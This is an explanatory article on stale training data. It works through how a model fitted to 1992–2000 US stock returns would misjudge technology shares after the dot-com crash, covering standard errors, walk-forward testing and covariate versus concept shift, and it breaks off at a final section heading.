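# Stale training data: how a model fitted to 1992–2000 stock returns could misjudge technology shares after the dot-com crash

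## The example and what technology shares did from 1992 to 2012

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer derives from past examples and uses to make predictions. If all the examples come from a limited period, the rule may rest on a pattern that held only then, and its predictions go wrong once conditions change. Practitioners call such training data stale. The problem affects forecasts of sales and prices as well as language models, whose training text stops at some date.

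Suppose someone fits a model to the returns of US shares from 1992 to 2000. Technology shares beat other shares in most of those years, so the model predicts that they will keep doing so. Much of the dot-com crash fell within the training years, but anyone who acted on the prediction at the start of 2001 would still have held technology shares through the rest of it, until October 2002. Over the next decade, technology shares trailed the market in most years but did better than it on average.

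### Returns, models and training windows

A share's return is its holder's gain over a period, as a percentage of the starting price. A share that begins the year at $100, ends it at $108 and pays a $2 dividend has a price return of 8% and a total return of 10%.

A model connects inputs to outcomes. Inputs are facts available before the event, such as the industry a company belongs to. The outcome is the thing to predict, here the share's return over the following year. The plainest model that can tell technology shares from others is

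predicted return = a + b × T

where T is 1 for a technology company and 0 for any other. Fitting the model means choosing the numbers a and b that bring its predictions closest to the returns already on record, usually by making the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. With a single yes-or-no input the solution is a pair of averages: a is the average return of the other shares, and b is the average return of technology shares minus a. Take two technology shares that returned 30% and 20% and two other shares that returned 12% and 8%. Then a is 10, b is 15, and the model predicts 25% for any technology share next year.

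The technology premium, b, is the average return of technology shares minus that of other shares over a stated period. It can be negative.

The training window is the period covered by a model's training data. In the example it runs from January 1992 to December 2000, but a modeler could have chosen a different period. *Detail for 5 Industry Portfolios*, from the Tuck School of Business, gives annual returns for groups of US shares going back to 1927. A modeler might still prefer recent years, reasoning that data from the economy of 1930 is of little use for modeling software companies.

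Either choice assumes that the data is stationary, meaning that its probability distribution does not change over time. If x is the input and y the outcome, the chance of seeing any particular pair (x, y) is the same in 1993 as in 2003. An average over past years estimates the mean of whatever process produced those years, and it is a sound forecast only if the same process produces the years to come. Write b̂ for the fitted premium, b₁ for the true average premium of the process at work in the training window, and b₂ for the true average premium afterwards. The error of the forecast then splits in two:

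b̂ − b₂ = (b̂ − b₁) + (b₁ − b₂)

The term b̂ − b₁ is ordinary estimation error, which tends to shrink as the modeler collects more data from the same process. The term b₁ − b₂ is zero when the data is stationary. When it is not zero, more data from the training window doesn't reduce it and only makes the modeler more confident in an outdated value.

Stationary returns, which come from a single unchanging distribution, can still vary widely. They can include a loss of 40% in one year and a gain of 60% in another, so one terrible year does not prove that anything has changed. Proof would require evidence of a regime change, which is a lasting change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. A regime is a period in which that relation is roughly stable, and statisticians call the date when one regime replaces another a structural break.

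### The record year by year

The Standard and Poor's 500 index (S&P 500) tracks 500 large US companies, weighted by market value. Its provider groups them into sectors, including information technology. The sector returns in S&P Global's performance matrix include dividends but begin only in 2000, so the Nasdaq Composite has to stand in for technology shares in the 1990s. That index covers nearly all shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, many of them in technology companies, and its returns exclude dividends.

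| Year | Nasdaq Composite, price return | Technology sector, total return | S&P 500, total return | Sector minus S&P 500, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | +15.45% | – | – | – |
| 1993 | +14.75% | – | – | – |
| 1994 | −3.20% | – | – | – |
| 1995 | +39.92% | – | – | – |
| 1996 | +22.71% | – | – | – |
| 1997 | +21.64% | – | – | – |
| 1998 | +39.63% | – | – | – |
| 1999 | +85.59% | – | – | – |
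| 2000 | −39.29% | −40.90% | −9.10% | −31.80 |
| 2001 | −21.05% | −25.87% | −11.89% | −13.98 |
| 2002 | −31.53% | −37.41% | −22.10% | −15.31 |
| 2003 | +50.01% | +47.23% | +28.68% | +18.55 |
| 2004 | +8.59% | +2.56% | +10.88% | −8.32 |
| 2005 | +1.37% | +0.99% | +4.91% | −3.92 |
| 2006 | +9.52% | +8.42% | +15.79% | −7.37 |
| 2007 | +9.81% | +16.31% | +5.49% | +10.82 |
| 2008 | −40.54% | −43.14% | −37.00% | −6.14 |
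| 2009 | +43.89% | +61.72% | +26.46% | +35.26 |
| 2010 | +16.91% | +10.19% | +15.06% | −4.87 |
| 2011 | −1.80% | +2.41% | +2.11% | +0.30 |
| 2012 | +15.91% | +14.82% | +16.00% | −1.18 |

The Nasdaq figures run from one year's last official close to the next year's. Other compilations differ a little. StatMuse, a statistics site, lists 84.34% for 1999, probably because it counts from the opening price on the first trading day. For 2021, DQYDJ, a personal finance site, gets 20.73% from the opening price and 21.39% from the previous close.

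The Nasdaq Composite is a reasonable stand-in for the technology sector. From 2000 to 2012, its annual return was within seven percentage points of the sector's in every year except 2009, when the sector did 18 points better.

The Nasdaq Composite rose 441% over the last five years of the 1990s, while the S&P 500, which represents the wider market, rose 220%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Many Changes in S&P 500 Raise Scrutiny of Tech Focus* (2001). The Nasdaq's lead widened toward the end of the boom. In 1998 the S&P 500 gained 26.7% before dividends (compounding the monthly figures from StatMuse), 13 points less than the Nasdaq. In 1999 it gained 19.5%, 66 points less than the Nasdaq.

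By an indirect estimate, the technology sector returned around 53% a year from 1995 to 1999, against 29% for the S&P 500. Carey (2014), in *Technology Stocks Post Highest Total Return In 20% Of Calendar Quarters*, gives average annual total returns from the end of 1994 to March 2014 of 10.44% for the sector and 9.62% for the index, which compound to growth by factors of 6.8 and 5.9. Dividing out S&P Global's yearly returns for 2000 to 2013, and assuming the first quarter of 2014 was flat, shows that the sector multiplied roughly eightfold from 1995 to 1999 and the index about three and a half times. Both annual rates are far above the averages for the whole period to March 2014, so the training window included years of unusually high returns for the whole market, and especially for technology. MSCI, in *Feeling Déjà Vu After 25 Years?*, attributes 74% of the US market's gains in the two years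 before the March 2000 peak to technology stocks.

Technology's lead was also consistent. Carey (2022), in *Technology Has Been The "Gold Standard" For Decades*, lists technology as the best sector in 1993, 1994, 1996, 1998 and 1999. In his earlier count by quarters, technology was the top sector in 16 of the 77 quarters from 1995 to March 2014, and ten of those 16 came during the boom, in the 20 quarters from 1995 to 1999. The other six came in the remaining 57 quarters, which is about as many as chance alone would produce with ten sectors in the index.

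People who watched the same record made the same prediction as the model. In January 1999 the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that technology stocks had consistently beaten the S&P 500 throughout the 1990s and called it a very long trend. A year later, the newspaper's *'99 Brings Astounding Gains in Tech, Other Funds* quoted Marshall Acuff, a strategist at the brokerage Salomon Smith Barney. He expected the earnings of technology and communications companies to keep growing faster than those of other companies, and their share prices to follow.

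### Taking technology out of the index

The last column of the table compares technology shares with the S&P 500, whereas the technology premium compares them with all other shares. Because the S&P 500 includes technology shares, it moves partly with them, so the gap between the sector and the index is always smaller than the gap between technology and other shares.

The correction is short. Let w be technology's share of the index's market value at the start of the year, t the sector's return, m the return of the whole index and o the return of the other shares. The index return is the weighted average

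m = w·t + (1 − w)·o

and rearranging gives

o = (m − w·t) / (1 − w)

t − o = (t − m) / (1 − w)

Dividing the gap in the table by 1 − w therefore gives the true gap. The adjustment made little difference early in the window, when technology was less than 10% of the index in June 1994 and 13.3% at the end of 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times. The weight rose to 29.9% by the end of 1999 and reached 35% in the second week of March 2000, when the true gap was about one and a half times the gap in the table.

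The correction changes the technology premium for 2000 from the table's −32 points to about −45. With w at 29.9%, the other shares in the index, taken together, returned about +4.5% that year, although the S&P 500 as a whole lost 9%. For 2001, with w at 21.9%, the other shares lost about 8% and the premium was about −18 points.

These results are approximate. The newspaper's weights use the sector definitions of the time, which left out some telecommunications and electronics companies that many investors considered technology. S&P also replaced 59 of the 500 companies during 2000, and 22 of the new ones were technology firms. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2020) gives the sector a weight of 33.6% in August 2000, higher than the newspaper's figures for the end of 1999 and the end of 2000. Using 33% instead of 29.9% in the formula raises the return of the other shares in 2000 from 4.5% to 6.6%, which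 does not change the conclusion. YCharts now provides an index of the S&P 500 without the sector, listed as *S&P 500 Ex-Information Technology Total Return*, which makes the calculation unnecessary.

The same arithmetic explains how the S&P 500 could do well in 1999 while much of the market did not. Technology supplied 65.2% of the index's return that year, according to Professional Adviser, and more US stocks fell than rose.

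### The dates of the crash

The dot-com crash, often called the 2002 crash, began in 2000 and ended in 2002. The Nasdaq Composite fell 78% in 31 months, from its highest close of 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000 to its lowest of 1,114.11 on 9 October 2002. The Associated Press reported that over the same period the S&P 500 fell 44% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 27%. The technology sector of the S&P 500 peaked slightly later than the Nasdaq, on 27 March 2000.

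A training window that includes the year 2000 includes a good part of the crash. The Nasdaq Composite ended 2000 at 2,470.52, already 51% below its peak. The yearly fall in the table is only 39% because the index first rose 24% between New Year and its peak on 10 March. It fell another 55% after the end of 2000.

The Nasdaq Composite grew by 27% a year, compounded, from the end of 1991 to the end of 1999, but by only 17% a year if 2000 is included. The data for 1992–2000 therefore include one very bad year for technology shares, outweighed by the eight years before it. Because the period is so short and returns varied so widely, the average return a model learns from it is probably imprecise.

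In the middle of 2000, observers had the same evidence and could not tell a passing setback from a regime change. The Los Angeles Times asked, in *Will Longtime Wallflowers Keep New Star Status?*, whether the returns of the past five years were giving way to a long period of much lower ones.

### After October 2002

An investor who trusted the model at the start of 2001 would have done poorly. The technology sector lost 54% over 2001 and 2002, while the S&P 500 lost 31%. Over the twelve years from the start of 2001 to the end of 2012, the sector returned a total of 6%, including dividends, compared with 36% for the index.

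Most of that damage came from the first two years. From 2003 to 2012 the sector beat the index by an average of 3.3 points a year, although it trailed in six of the ten years, which is consistent with the earlier pattern no longer holding. Morningstar's *Are Stock Investors in for Another Tech Wreck?* puts technology at 15% of the US market in late 2001. If technology made up that much of the index throughout the decade, its average lead over other shares would be about 3.9 points. The lead came from rebounds in 2003 and 2009. Without those two years, the sector trailed the index by an average of 2.6 points a year.

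Averages of yearly returns also overstate the growth of a volatile investment. The sector lost 43% in 2008 and gained 62% in 2009, an average gain of 9% a year, but an investor who held it for both years ended up 8% down. Compounded over the whole decade, the sector returned 8.6% a year and the index 7.1%, which narrows the sector's lead to 1.5 percentage points.

How technology shares did after the boom thus depends heavily on the starting date. From the beginning of 2000 to the end of 2012, the sector lost 37% while the index gained 24%. From the beginning of 2003 to the same end date, the sector did better than the index. This record is hard to read as a single lasting reversal. It seems simpler to say that the sector lost its exceptional lead of the late 1990s, with a violent correction along the way, and that the gap between the sector and the index was small and irregular afterwards.

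The sector recovered slowly. At the end of March 2014 its price index was still 40% below its peak, by Carey's figures. The Nasdaq Composite did not close above its March 2000 high until 23 April 2015. With dividends included, an investor who bought the sector at the start of 2000 had roughly broken even by the end of 2015, but then had a loss again. First Trust's *How Large Company Stocks Have Performed In The New Millennium* puts the sector's cumulative return at −5.64% in January 2016.

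The technology sector then beat the index in ten of the twelve years from 2013 to 2024, by 9.4 points a year on average, and trailed only in 2013 and 2022. A modeler who had refitted the model on 2000–2012 alone would have found the sector trailing the index by 2.2 points a year and would have made the opposite error, underestimating technology. According to Novel Investor, an investing site whose table of sector returns includes 2025, the sector has returned 20.75% a year since 2011 and the index 14.07%. Over the 25 years from the end of 1999 to the end of 2024, including the crash, the sector returned 8.27% a year and the index 7.70%.

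CME Group compared sectors across decades in *In 2020 Equities Are Partying Like It's 1999* and found that those that led in the 1990s largely led again in the 2010s, with a correlation of 0.68. On that evidence, the pattern in the training window failed for about a decade and then returned. In Morningstar's data for 1989 to 2025, whenever the best sector of a ten-year period had gained 20% a year or more, it lost money over the next ten years. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because the ten-year periods overlap and the qualifying cases are probably all the technology boom measured from slightly different months.

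By June 2026 technology made up more than 39% of the S&P 500, a record and more than at the height of the dot-com boom, as Krauskopf reported in *US tech stocks' market dominance reaches new heights and presents new risks*. At that weight, technology's premium over the other shares in the index is more than 1.6 times its premium over the index as a whole. The Nasdaq Composite closed at 27,599.89 on 6 October 2026, about 25 times its low of October 2002.

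## What a model learns from the years 1992 to 2000

The model, fitted to yearly returns from 1992 to 2000, gives a technology premium of about 7 percentage points a year, with a margin of error wider than the premium. Leaving out 2000 raises the estimate to about 12 points, which is still statistically weak. The same data can look far more conclusive when a modeler counts thousands of shares as separate evidence.

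### The fitted premium

The model is the equation introduced earlier, with an error term for everything about a share's return that it leaves out:

return = a + b × T + error

As before, minimizing the squared errors sets a to the average return of the non-technology shares and b to the technology premium in the training window.

All the fits below use one series, the Nasdaq Composite's yearly price return minus the S&P 500's. The Nasdaq represents technology shares and the S&P 500 represents the others. Neither return includes dividends. The difference was 11.0, 7.7, −1.7, 5.8, 2.4, −9.4, 13.0 and 66.1 percentage points in the years 1992 to 1999, and −29.1 points in 2000.

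From 1992 to 1999 the Nasdaq returned 29.6% a year on average and the S&P 500 returned 17.7%, which makes a 17.7 and b 11.9. Adding the year 2000 lowers a to 14.6 and b to 7.3, so the model predicted a return of 21.9% for technology shares in 2001. The Nasdaq lost 21.1% that year, which means the prediction was 43 points too high. Of those points, 15 came from the technology premium, b, and 28 came from a, the model's estimate of the annual return on shares in general.

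The premium depends heavily on 1999. That year accounted for 70% of the Nasdaq's total lead from 1992 to 1999. Without it, b falls from 11.9 to 4.1 in the shorter window and from 7.3 to almost zero in the longer one.

Other data would give somewhat different premiums. NYU Stern's *Annual Returns on Stock, T.Bonds and T.Bills* lists S&P 500 returns with dividends. Those returns give premiums of 9.4 and 5.0 points if the Nasdaq's smaller dividends are still left out, so the correct figures, with dividends on both sides, lie between these and the ones above. The choice of data for technology shares matters more. In 1998 the Nasdaq led the S&P 500 by 13 points, but the average technology fund gained 53.4% and the average US stock fund 13.7%, according to the Morningstar figures in the Los Angeles Times. Carey lists technology as the best sector of the S&P 500 in 1994, a year in which the Nasdaq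 trailed the index. The Nasdaq understates technology's lead over the market, and the model would probably have learned a larger premium from the sector's own returns.

### The standard error

A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the same process could produce the data again. For an average of n independent yearly gaps with standard deviation s, it is

standard error = s / √n

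The gaps of 1992–1999 have a standard deviation of 23.0 points, so the standard error of b is 23.0 / √8, or 8.1 points. The t-value, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, is 1.46. Including 2000 changes the standard deviation to 25.5, the standard error to 8.5 and the t-value to 0.86. With so few years of data, statisticians usually want a t-value of at least 2.3 or 2.4 before they reject a true premium of zero.

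The 95% ranges for the true premium are −7 to +31 points for the shorter window and −12 to +27 for the longer one. These ranges are approximate because the method assumes roughly bell-shaped data and 1999 is an extreme outlier. A cruder test that ignores the size of the gaps gives a similar result. The Nasdaq led in six of the eight years to 1999, and a fair coin gives six or more heads in eight tosses about 14% of the time.

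Regression software would report a standard error of 10.5 for 1992–1999 if it treated the 16 yearly returns as unrelated observations. But the two indexes tend to rise and fall together, and using the gap between them each year removes this shared movement, which gives a smaller standard error. A separate measurement supports the smaller figure. S&P Dow Jones Indices found that the technology sector's returns relative to the S&P 500 had an annualized volatility of 23% from December 1996 to December 2000, the same as the standard deviation of the yearly gaps. For 2016–2020, this volatility was 9.5%.

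If the true premium were 7.3 points and the yearly gaps kept a standard deviation of 25.5, a modeler would need about 49 years of data to expect a t-value of 2. Those 49 years would help only if the data were stationary throughout.

### Why thousands of shares add little

The Tuck School of Business publishes monthly returns for US industries from July 1926. Each June, it sorts every stock on three US exchanges into an industry, using the industry code that applied at the time. For 1992 to 2000, this gives a modeler 108 monthly returns per industry. Records for individual shares provide far more data, with 500 technology shares and 500 others yielding 108,000 monthly returns over the same period.

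Treating these as independent produces a tiny standard error. But shares move together, so one bad month for technology appears in hundreds of rows. Suppose N shares each have a standard deviation σ and every pair has a correlation ρ. The variance of their average return adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

variance of the mean = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The second term in the last bracket shrinks as N grows, but ρ remains. With σ at 15% a month, ρ at 0.2 and N at 500, the true standard error of one month's average is 6.7%. The naive formula, σ / √N, gives 0.67%, about ten times too small. The 500 shares provide about as much information about their common average as five independent shares would, and adding more shares could not raise that number above five.

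Some of this error disappears when the modeler compares technology shares with other shares, because a movement common to both groups cancels. Let ρ be the correlation between two shares in the same group and γ the correlation between shares in different groups. With N shares in each group,

variance of the gap = 2σ²(ρ − γ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If γ is 0.1 and the other values are as before, the monthly gap has a standard deviation of 6.8%, or about 23% a year. These correlations are assumptions, but they reproduce the volatility that S&P Dow Jones Indices measured. Over 108 months, the standard error of the yearly premium is then 7.8 points, compared with 1.1 points in the naive calculation. The correct t-value for a premium of 7.3 points is therefore 0.9, although the naive calculation gives 6.7, which looks like overwhelming evidence.

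Using months instead of years does not help either. If the monthly gap has standard deviation s, the yearly gap has standard deviation s√12, and over Y years

12 × s / √(12Y) = s√12 / √Y

The left side is the standard error of the yearly premium from monthly data, and the right side is the same standard error from yearly data. More frequent returns improve the estimate of volatility but not the estimate of the average, which improves only with a longer period.

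In *Can Machines "Learn" Finance?*, Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz (2020), who work at the fund manager AQR, treat this scarcity as the main obstacle to machine learning in investment. They argue that the number of independent returns limits the size of a model, however many inputs a researcher collects. Satellite images and news text add inputs but no returns. Investors have to wait for more returns, while a maker of self-driving cars can collect more data by driving further. Among 100 portfolios of US stocks grouped by size and value, they found an average correlation of 71% between pairs, and three common factors accounted for at least 80% of the shared variation from 1927 to 2019. In many five-year stretches, a single factor was enough.

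Forecasting returns over longer periods does not solve the shortage of data, because it leaves fewer separate observations. Israel and colleagues predicted US market returns from the ratio of prices to ten years of past earnings, using data from 1926 to 2018. The ratio explained 0.5% of the variation in monthly returns and 29.6% in five-year returns, but the number of separate observations fell from 1,115 to 19. The 1992–2000 training window contains only one complete, separate five-year period.

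Their figures also suggest that a premium of 12 points should have aroused suspicion. An average share has an expected return of about 5% a year more than cash, with a volatility of nearly 40%, so the fitted premium was more than twice the reward for owning a typical share. Traders who expect such a gain buy until the price has risen enough to remove most of it. Predicting returns is harder in this respect than recognizing cats in photographs, because cats do not change when software learns to recognize them.

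### Cross-validation and walk-forward tests

Cross-validation tests a model on data held out from fitting. In the common random version, a modeler shuffles the rows, divides them into five parts, fits the model on four and scores it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once.

Testing on shuffled stock-months is almost worthless because technology shares from March 1999 appear in both the training and the test parts, so the model has already learned from the month it is supposed to predict. Under the assumptions above, the premium in the held-out fifth would typically be within about three points of that in the rest, and a modeler would conclude that the pattern is reliable.

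Holding out whole years is a better test because it shows that the evidence for a premium was weak. If the model predicts each year from 1992 to 1999 using the average gap of the other seven, its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 24.6 points, the same as for a forecast of no premium. When 2000 is included, the model's error is 27.1 points, compared with 25.1 for the forecast of no premium.

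Neither version of cross-validation can detect a regime change after the 1992–2000 window, because every test year comes from inside it. Cross-validation estimates the prediction error caused by b̂ − b₁, the error in measuring the training-period premium, but it gives no information about b₁ − b₂, the difference between that premium and the later one.

In a walk-forward test, the modeler fits the model only on data before a chosen date and scores it only on data after that date, then moves the date forward and repeats. In the table below, each forecast is the average of all earlier gaps from 1992 onward. The errors use unrounded figures.

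| Year | Forecast premium | Actual gap | Error (actual minus forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | +5.7 | +5.8 | +0.1 |
| 1996 | +5.7 | +2.4 | −3.3 |
| 1997 | +5.1 | −9.4 | −14.4 |
| 1998 | +2.7 | +13.0 | +10.3 |
| 1999 | +4.1 | +66.1 | +61.9 |
| 2000 | +11.9 | −29.1 | −41.0 |
| 2001 | +7.3 | −8.0 | −15.3 |
| 2002 | +5.8 | −8.2 | −13.9 |

At the end of 1999 this test slightly favored the model, whose typical error since 1995 was 28.9 points, against 30.5 for a forecast of zero. The advantage came entirely from 1999, when both forecasts had large errors and the model's was slightly smaller. By the end of 2000 the typical error since 1995 was 31.2 points for the model and 30.3 for the zero forecast, which was a reason to doubt the model but hardly a clear warning. In 2001 and 2002 the model's typical error was 14.6 points, against 8.1 for the zero forecast.

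A walk-forward test is therefore more realistic than random cross-validation, but it still covers only conditions that have already occurred. If the whole window belongs to one market regime, a model can pass every step and still fail in the next regime. The years 1992–1999 were nearly uniform in that the S&P 500 fell only once, by 1.5% in 1994, when the Nasdaq did worse. The S&P 500 fell again in 2000, 2001, 2002 and 2008, and the Nasdaq fell further each time. The S&P 500 clearly rose in 15 of the years from 1992 to 2012, and the Nasdaq beat it in 11 of those.

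Monthly data also show technology shares moving further than the market in both directions. According to S&P Global, from 2000 to 2024 the technology sector lost an average of 7.7% in the market's worst months, while the index lost 6.3%. In the best months, the sector gained 6.3% and the index 5.1%. If technology moves about 1.2 times as far as the market, a market rising 17.7% a year would by itself produce about 3.5 percentage points of the premium fitted to 1992–1999. A model whose only input is T cannot separate this sensitivity from a lasting advantage, and it has little chance to learn the difference from a window with one mildly bad year.

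Tests on past data also lose value when a modeler runs them many times. If someone tries a hundred independent models with no predictive power, the best will on average have a t-value of about 2.5. *Investorbots*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarizes a review by Wojtek Buczynski and colleagues of 27 studies that used machine learning to forecast markets. The studies often trained up to hundreds of models and reported the best results, and most ignored trading costs. The real fund that the reviewers considered closest to a success had consistently trailed the S&P 500.

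### Trees and neural networks

A more sophisticated model with the same single input would learn the same thing. A decision tree splits the data using yes-or-no tests and predicts the average outcome in each group. With T as its only input, it can only separate technology shares from the rest, so it predicts the 1992–2000 averages of 14.6% and 21.9%. A neural network combines many simple calculations and adjusts their weights to reduce its errors. Its input here also has only two possible values, so if trained fully on squared error, it predicts the same two averages.

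More inputs give such models more ways to go wrong. Suppose a tree predicts the yearly gap from the date and can split 1992–2000 only once. The split that most reduces the squared error puts 2000 in one group and the eight earlier years in the other. Every later date then falls in the same group as 2000, so the tree predicts a gap of −29 points for 2001 and every year after. If the modeler changes a minor technical setting to require at least two years in each group, the best split comes after 1997 and the prediction rises by 46 points to +17.

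Many neural networks extend their predictions in a straight line beyond the training data. A network flexible enough to match both 1999 and 2000 exactly could continue the 95-point drop between those years and predict a gap of about −124 points for 2001.

Flexible models can still be useful when there is enough data. Israel and colleagues describe a study by Gu, Kelly and Xiu in which trees and neural networks chose stocks better than a simple regression with three inputs, largely because they could detect inputs that mattered in combination. Israel and colleagues call the gains meaningful but not revolutionary, and note that the results left out trading costs and that the regression was an easy benchmark to beat. They also cite an image-recognition network with about 61 million adjustable numbers, whereas nine yearly gaps are too few to determine even one such number reliably.

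The usual protection is regularization, which holds a model back from fitting every detail of its data. One form pulls an estimate toward a value that seemed reasonable beforehand. Suppose a modeler had expected a premium near zero, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Weighing that expectation against the data gives

7.3 × 3² / (3² + 8.5²) = 0.8

so the forecast drops from 7.3 points to 0.8. This would have reduced the errors of 2001 and 2002, but it depends on the modeler's prior judgment, which nine years of returns can barely correct.

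### Refitting after the crash

By the end of 2002, a modeler could have dropped the boom years and refitted the model on the three most recent years, or added those three years to the old data. The table compares both choices with the original fits; a positive error means the forecast was too high. The Nasdaq beat the S&P 500 by 23.6 percentage points in 2003 and by an average of 4.7 percentage points a year from 2003 to 2012.

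| Training window | Fitted premium | Standard error | t-value | Error for 2003 | Error for the 2003–2012 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | +11.9 | 8.1 | 1.46 | −11.8 | +7.2 |
| 1992–2000 | +7.3 | 8.5 | 0.86 | −16.3 | +2.6 |
| 2000–2002 | −15.1 | 7.0 | −2.15 | −38.7 | −19.8 |
| 1992–2002 | +4.5 | 7.1 | 0.63 | −19.1 | −0.2 |
| None (forecast of zero) | 0 | – | – | −23.6 | −4.7 |

The model fitted to the most recent data, from 2000–2002, gave the worst forecast. It predicted that technology would trail by 15 points a year, just before one of technology's best years. Its t-value was also the furthest from zero, although with three observations the usual threshold for significance is 4.3 rather than 2. By S&P Global's figures, the technology sector itself trailed the index by an average of 20 points a year from 2000 to 2002 and then beat it by 18.6 points in 2003, so a forecast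 based on those returns would also have been wrong by 39 points.

For 2003 alone, the model fitted only to pre-crash data gave the closest forecast. That does not make it a good model, because its forecast for 2000 was off by 41 points, and 2003 was a rebound year in which the highest forecast happened to be the closest.

The average for the full 1992–2002 window was within 0.2 points of the average for the following decade, but with a standard error of 7.1 points, a match that close is mostly luck. The original 1992–2000 fit was 2.6 points too high for that decade, well within its margin of error. From the start of 2001, when an investor would first have used it, through 2012, the model was 4.7 points a year too high.

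Even over much longer periods, the technology sector's lead over the S&P 500 varies with the start date. Carey's cumulative returns to August 2022 imply a compound lead of 3.8 percentage points a year over the 30 years from 1992, 1.9 points over the 25 years from 1997, and 4.0 points over the 20 years from 2002.

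## What changed when technology shares fell

Technology shares beat the S&P 500 on average from 1992 to 2000, then trailed it in 2001 and 2002. The link between a company's industry and its return may have changed, or it may have stayed the same while technology companies became far more expensive than they had been for most of the training window. Technology's higher returns in the 1990s may also have been luck.

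### Covariate, concept and label shift

Training data is a sample from a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of seeing input x together with outcome y. Any joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x)

P(x) describes how often each input occurs, which in this example is the proportion of companies that are technology companies. P(y given x) describes the outcomes that follow a particular input, which here means one distribution of returns for technology shares and another for the rest.

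Data stops being stationary when either factor changes. Statisticians distinguish three types of change:

| Type | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | P(x) may or may not |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) |

Papers define label shift differently. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how neural networks handle change over time, uses the term for any change in P(y), the overall distribution of outcomes. *SHIFT15M* (2021), which describes a fashion dataset, uses the narrower definition in the table and calls it target shift.

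Label shift in the narrow sense usually changes P(y given x) as well. Suppose 60% of all shares rise in one year, and technology companies make up 30% of the risers and 10% of the fallers. A technology share then has an 82% chance of rising and any other share a 54% chance. If only 30% of shares rise the next year, but the make-up of risers and fallers stays the same, the chances drop to 56% and 25%. The odds of a rise fall by the same factor for both groups, so technology shares are still more likely to rise than others. Label shift can therefore describe a bad year for the whole market but not a year like 2000, when technology shares fell and the rest of the S&P 500, taken together, rose.

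### The model with only a technology flag

The original model's only input is the technology flag T, and it predicts a separate average return for each group. Covariate shift therefore cannot make its predictions wrong. If technology companies become more numerous, the technology prediction applies more often, but both predictions remain correct.

Technology's weight in the S&P 500 rose by about 20 percentage points between 1994 and the end of 1999. If the premium had stayed at 7.3 points, that increase would have raised the index's yearly return by about 1.5 points. Instead, the index lost 9% in 2000. Unless chance alone explains the difference, P(y given x) changed, which makes this an example of concept shift.

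*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a formula that divides a model's loss of accuracy between the two causes. Let L₀(x) be the average error for input x under the old conditions and L₁(x) the average error under the new ones. Then

change in error = [new-mix average of L₀ − old-mix average of L₀] + new-mix average of (L₁ − L₀)

The bracket is the part due to covariate shift, and the last term is the part due to concept shift. Suppose technology shares grow from 20% to 30% of the data, their average squared error rises from 900 to 1,600, and that of other shares rises from 400 to 500. The overall error then rises from 500 to 830. Covariate shift accounts for 50 of the 330 extra points, because technology shares were already harder to predict and now make up more of the data. Concept shift accounts for the other 280.

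This division is hard to calculate from real data. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) points out that each observation comes with an outcome from only one of the two distributions. Nobody can observe what a share of 1995 would have returned under the conditions of 2001. A common solution is to fit one model to the old data and another to the new, then compare them, but that works poorly when new data is scarce. At the end of 2002, a modeler had only two yearly gaps from after the training window.

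### Adding the price as an input

A modeler could also have given the model a valuation, such as a company's market value divided by its yearly sales. Call this ratio v. The return distribution for technology shares is a mixture of the distributions at each valuation:

P(y given T) = sum over v of P(y given T, v) × P(v given T)

If technology companies become more expensive, P(v given T) changes, and so does P(y given T), even if P(y given T, v) stays the same. In that case, the change is a concept shift for a model that uses only T, but a covariate shift for a model that uses both T and v.

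Suppose the technology premium always equals 15 − 2v points. In the training window, v averages 4 and the premium averages 7 points. Then v rises to 15 and the premium falls to −15 points. A modeler who had only T would find that the relation had reversed, but one who also had v could discover that the same rule applied throughout.

To find that rule, a model would still have had to extrapolate. If v lay between 2 and 6 in the training data, a straight line fitted to that data could give the right answer at 15. A decision tree, which predicts one average per group, would treat a ratio of 15 like the highest ratios in the training data. If those ratios averaged 5.5, the tree would predict a premium of +4 and miss by 19 points.

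Prices in 1999 were outside the earlier range. In the economist Robert Shiller's data, the S&P 500 stood at about 44 times its average earnings of the previous ten years in December 1999, compared with a high before the 1990s of about 33, in 1929. Internet companies were more extreme. In a talk on hedge funds and the technology bubble, Brunnermeier and Nagel cited an estimate that Internet share prices implied earnings growth of about 3,000% in ten years, even if investors required no return in the meantime.

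Such prices provide limited evidence because old and new values of P(y given x) can be compared only for inputs that occur in both periods. When a valuation has no precedent, there is no old relation that could have changed. Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* illustrates this with a diagram of two overlapping distributions. It therefore divides a loss of accuracy into three steps: a different mix of familiar inputs, a change in outcomes for inputs common to both periods, and new inputs.

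The remedies differ too. For a different mix of familiar inputs, a modeler can weight each old example by

weight(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

so that the training data resembles the new data. This fails for a valuation of 15 if no old example had one, because there is nothing to weight. The remedy for new inputs is to collect outcomes for them, but a forecaster in January 2000 would have had to wait a year for the returns. For concept shift, Namkoong recommends collecting new data or changing the inputs.

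Adding valuation as an input would have turned only part of the problem into covariate shift. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) sorted Nasdaq shares every month into five groups by the ratio of price to sales. The most expensive group quadrupled in value over about two years to March 2000, then lost more than half of those gains by the end of the year. The boom and the crash had little effect on the other groups. A model fitted to the boom would have learned that expensive shares do best, but this relation reversed in March 2000.

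The diagnosis also depends on how valuation is measured. Each of the five groups always contains about a fifth of the companies, so the distribution of ranks stays the same however high prices go. If the model uses ranks, only concept shift can explain the crash, but if it uses the ratio itself, covariate shift is also possible. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes covariate shift as the assumption that the observed inputs explain the whole change, but this model has only two inputs, so the assumption is a strong one.

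### How common concept shift is

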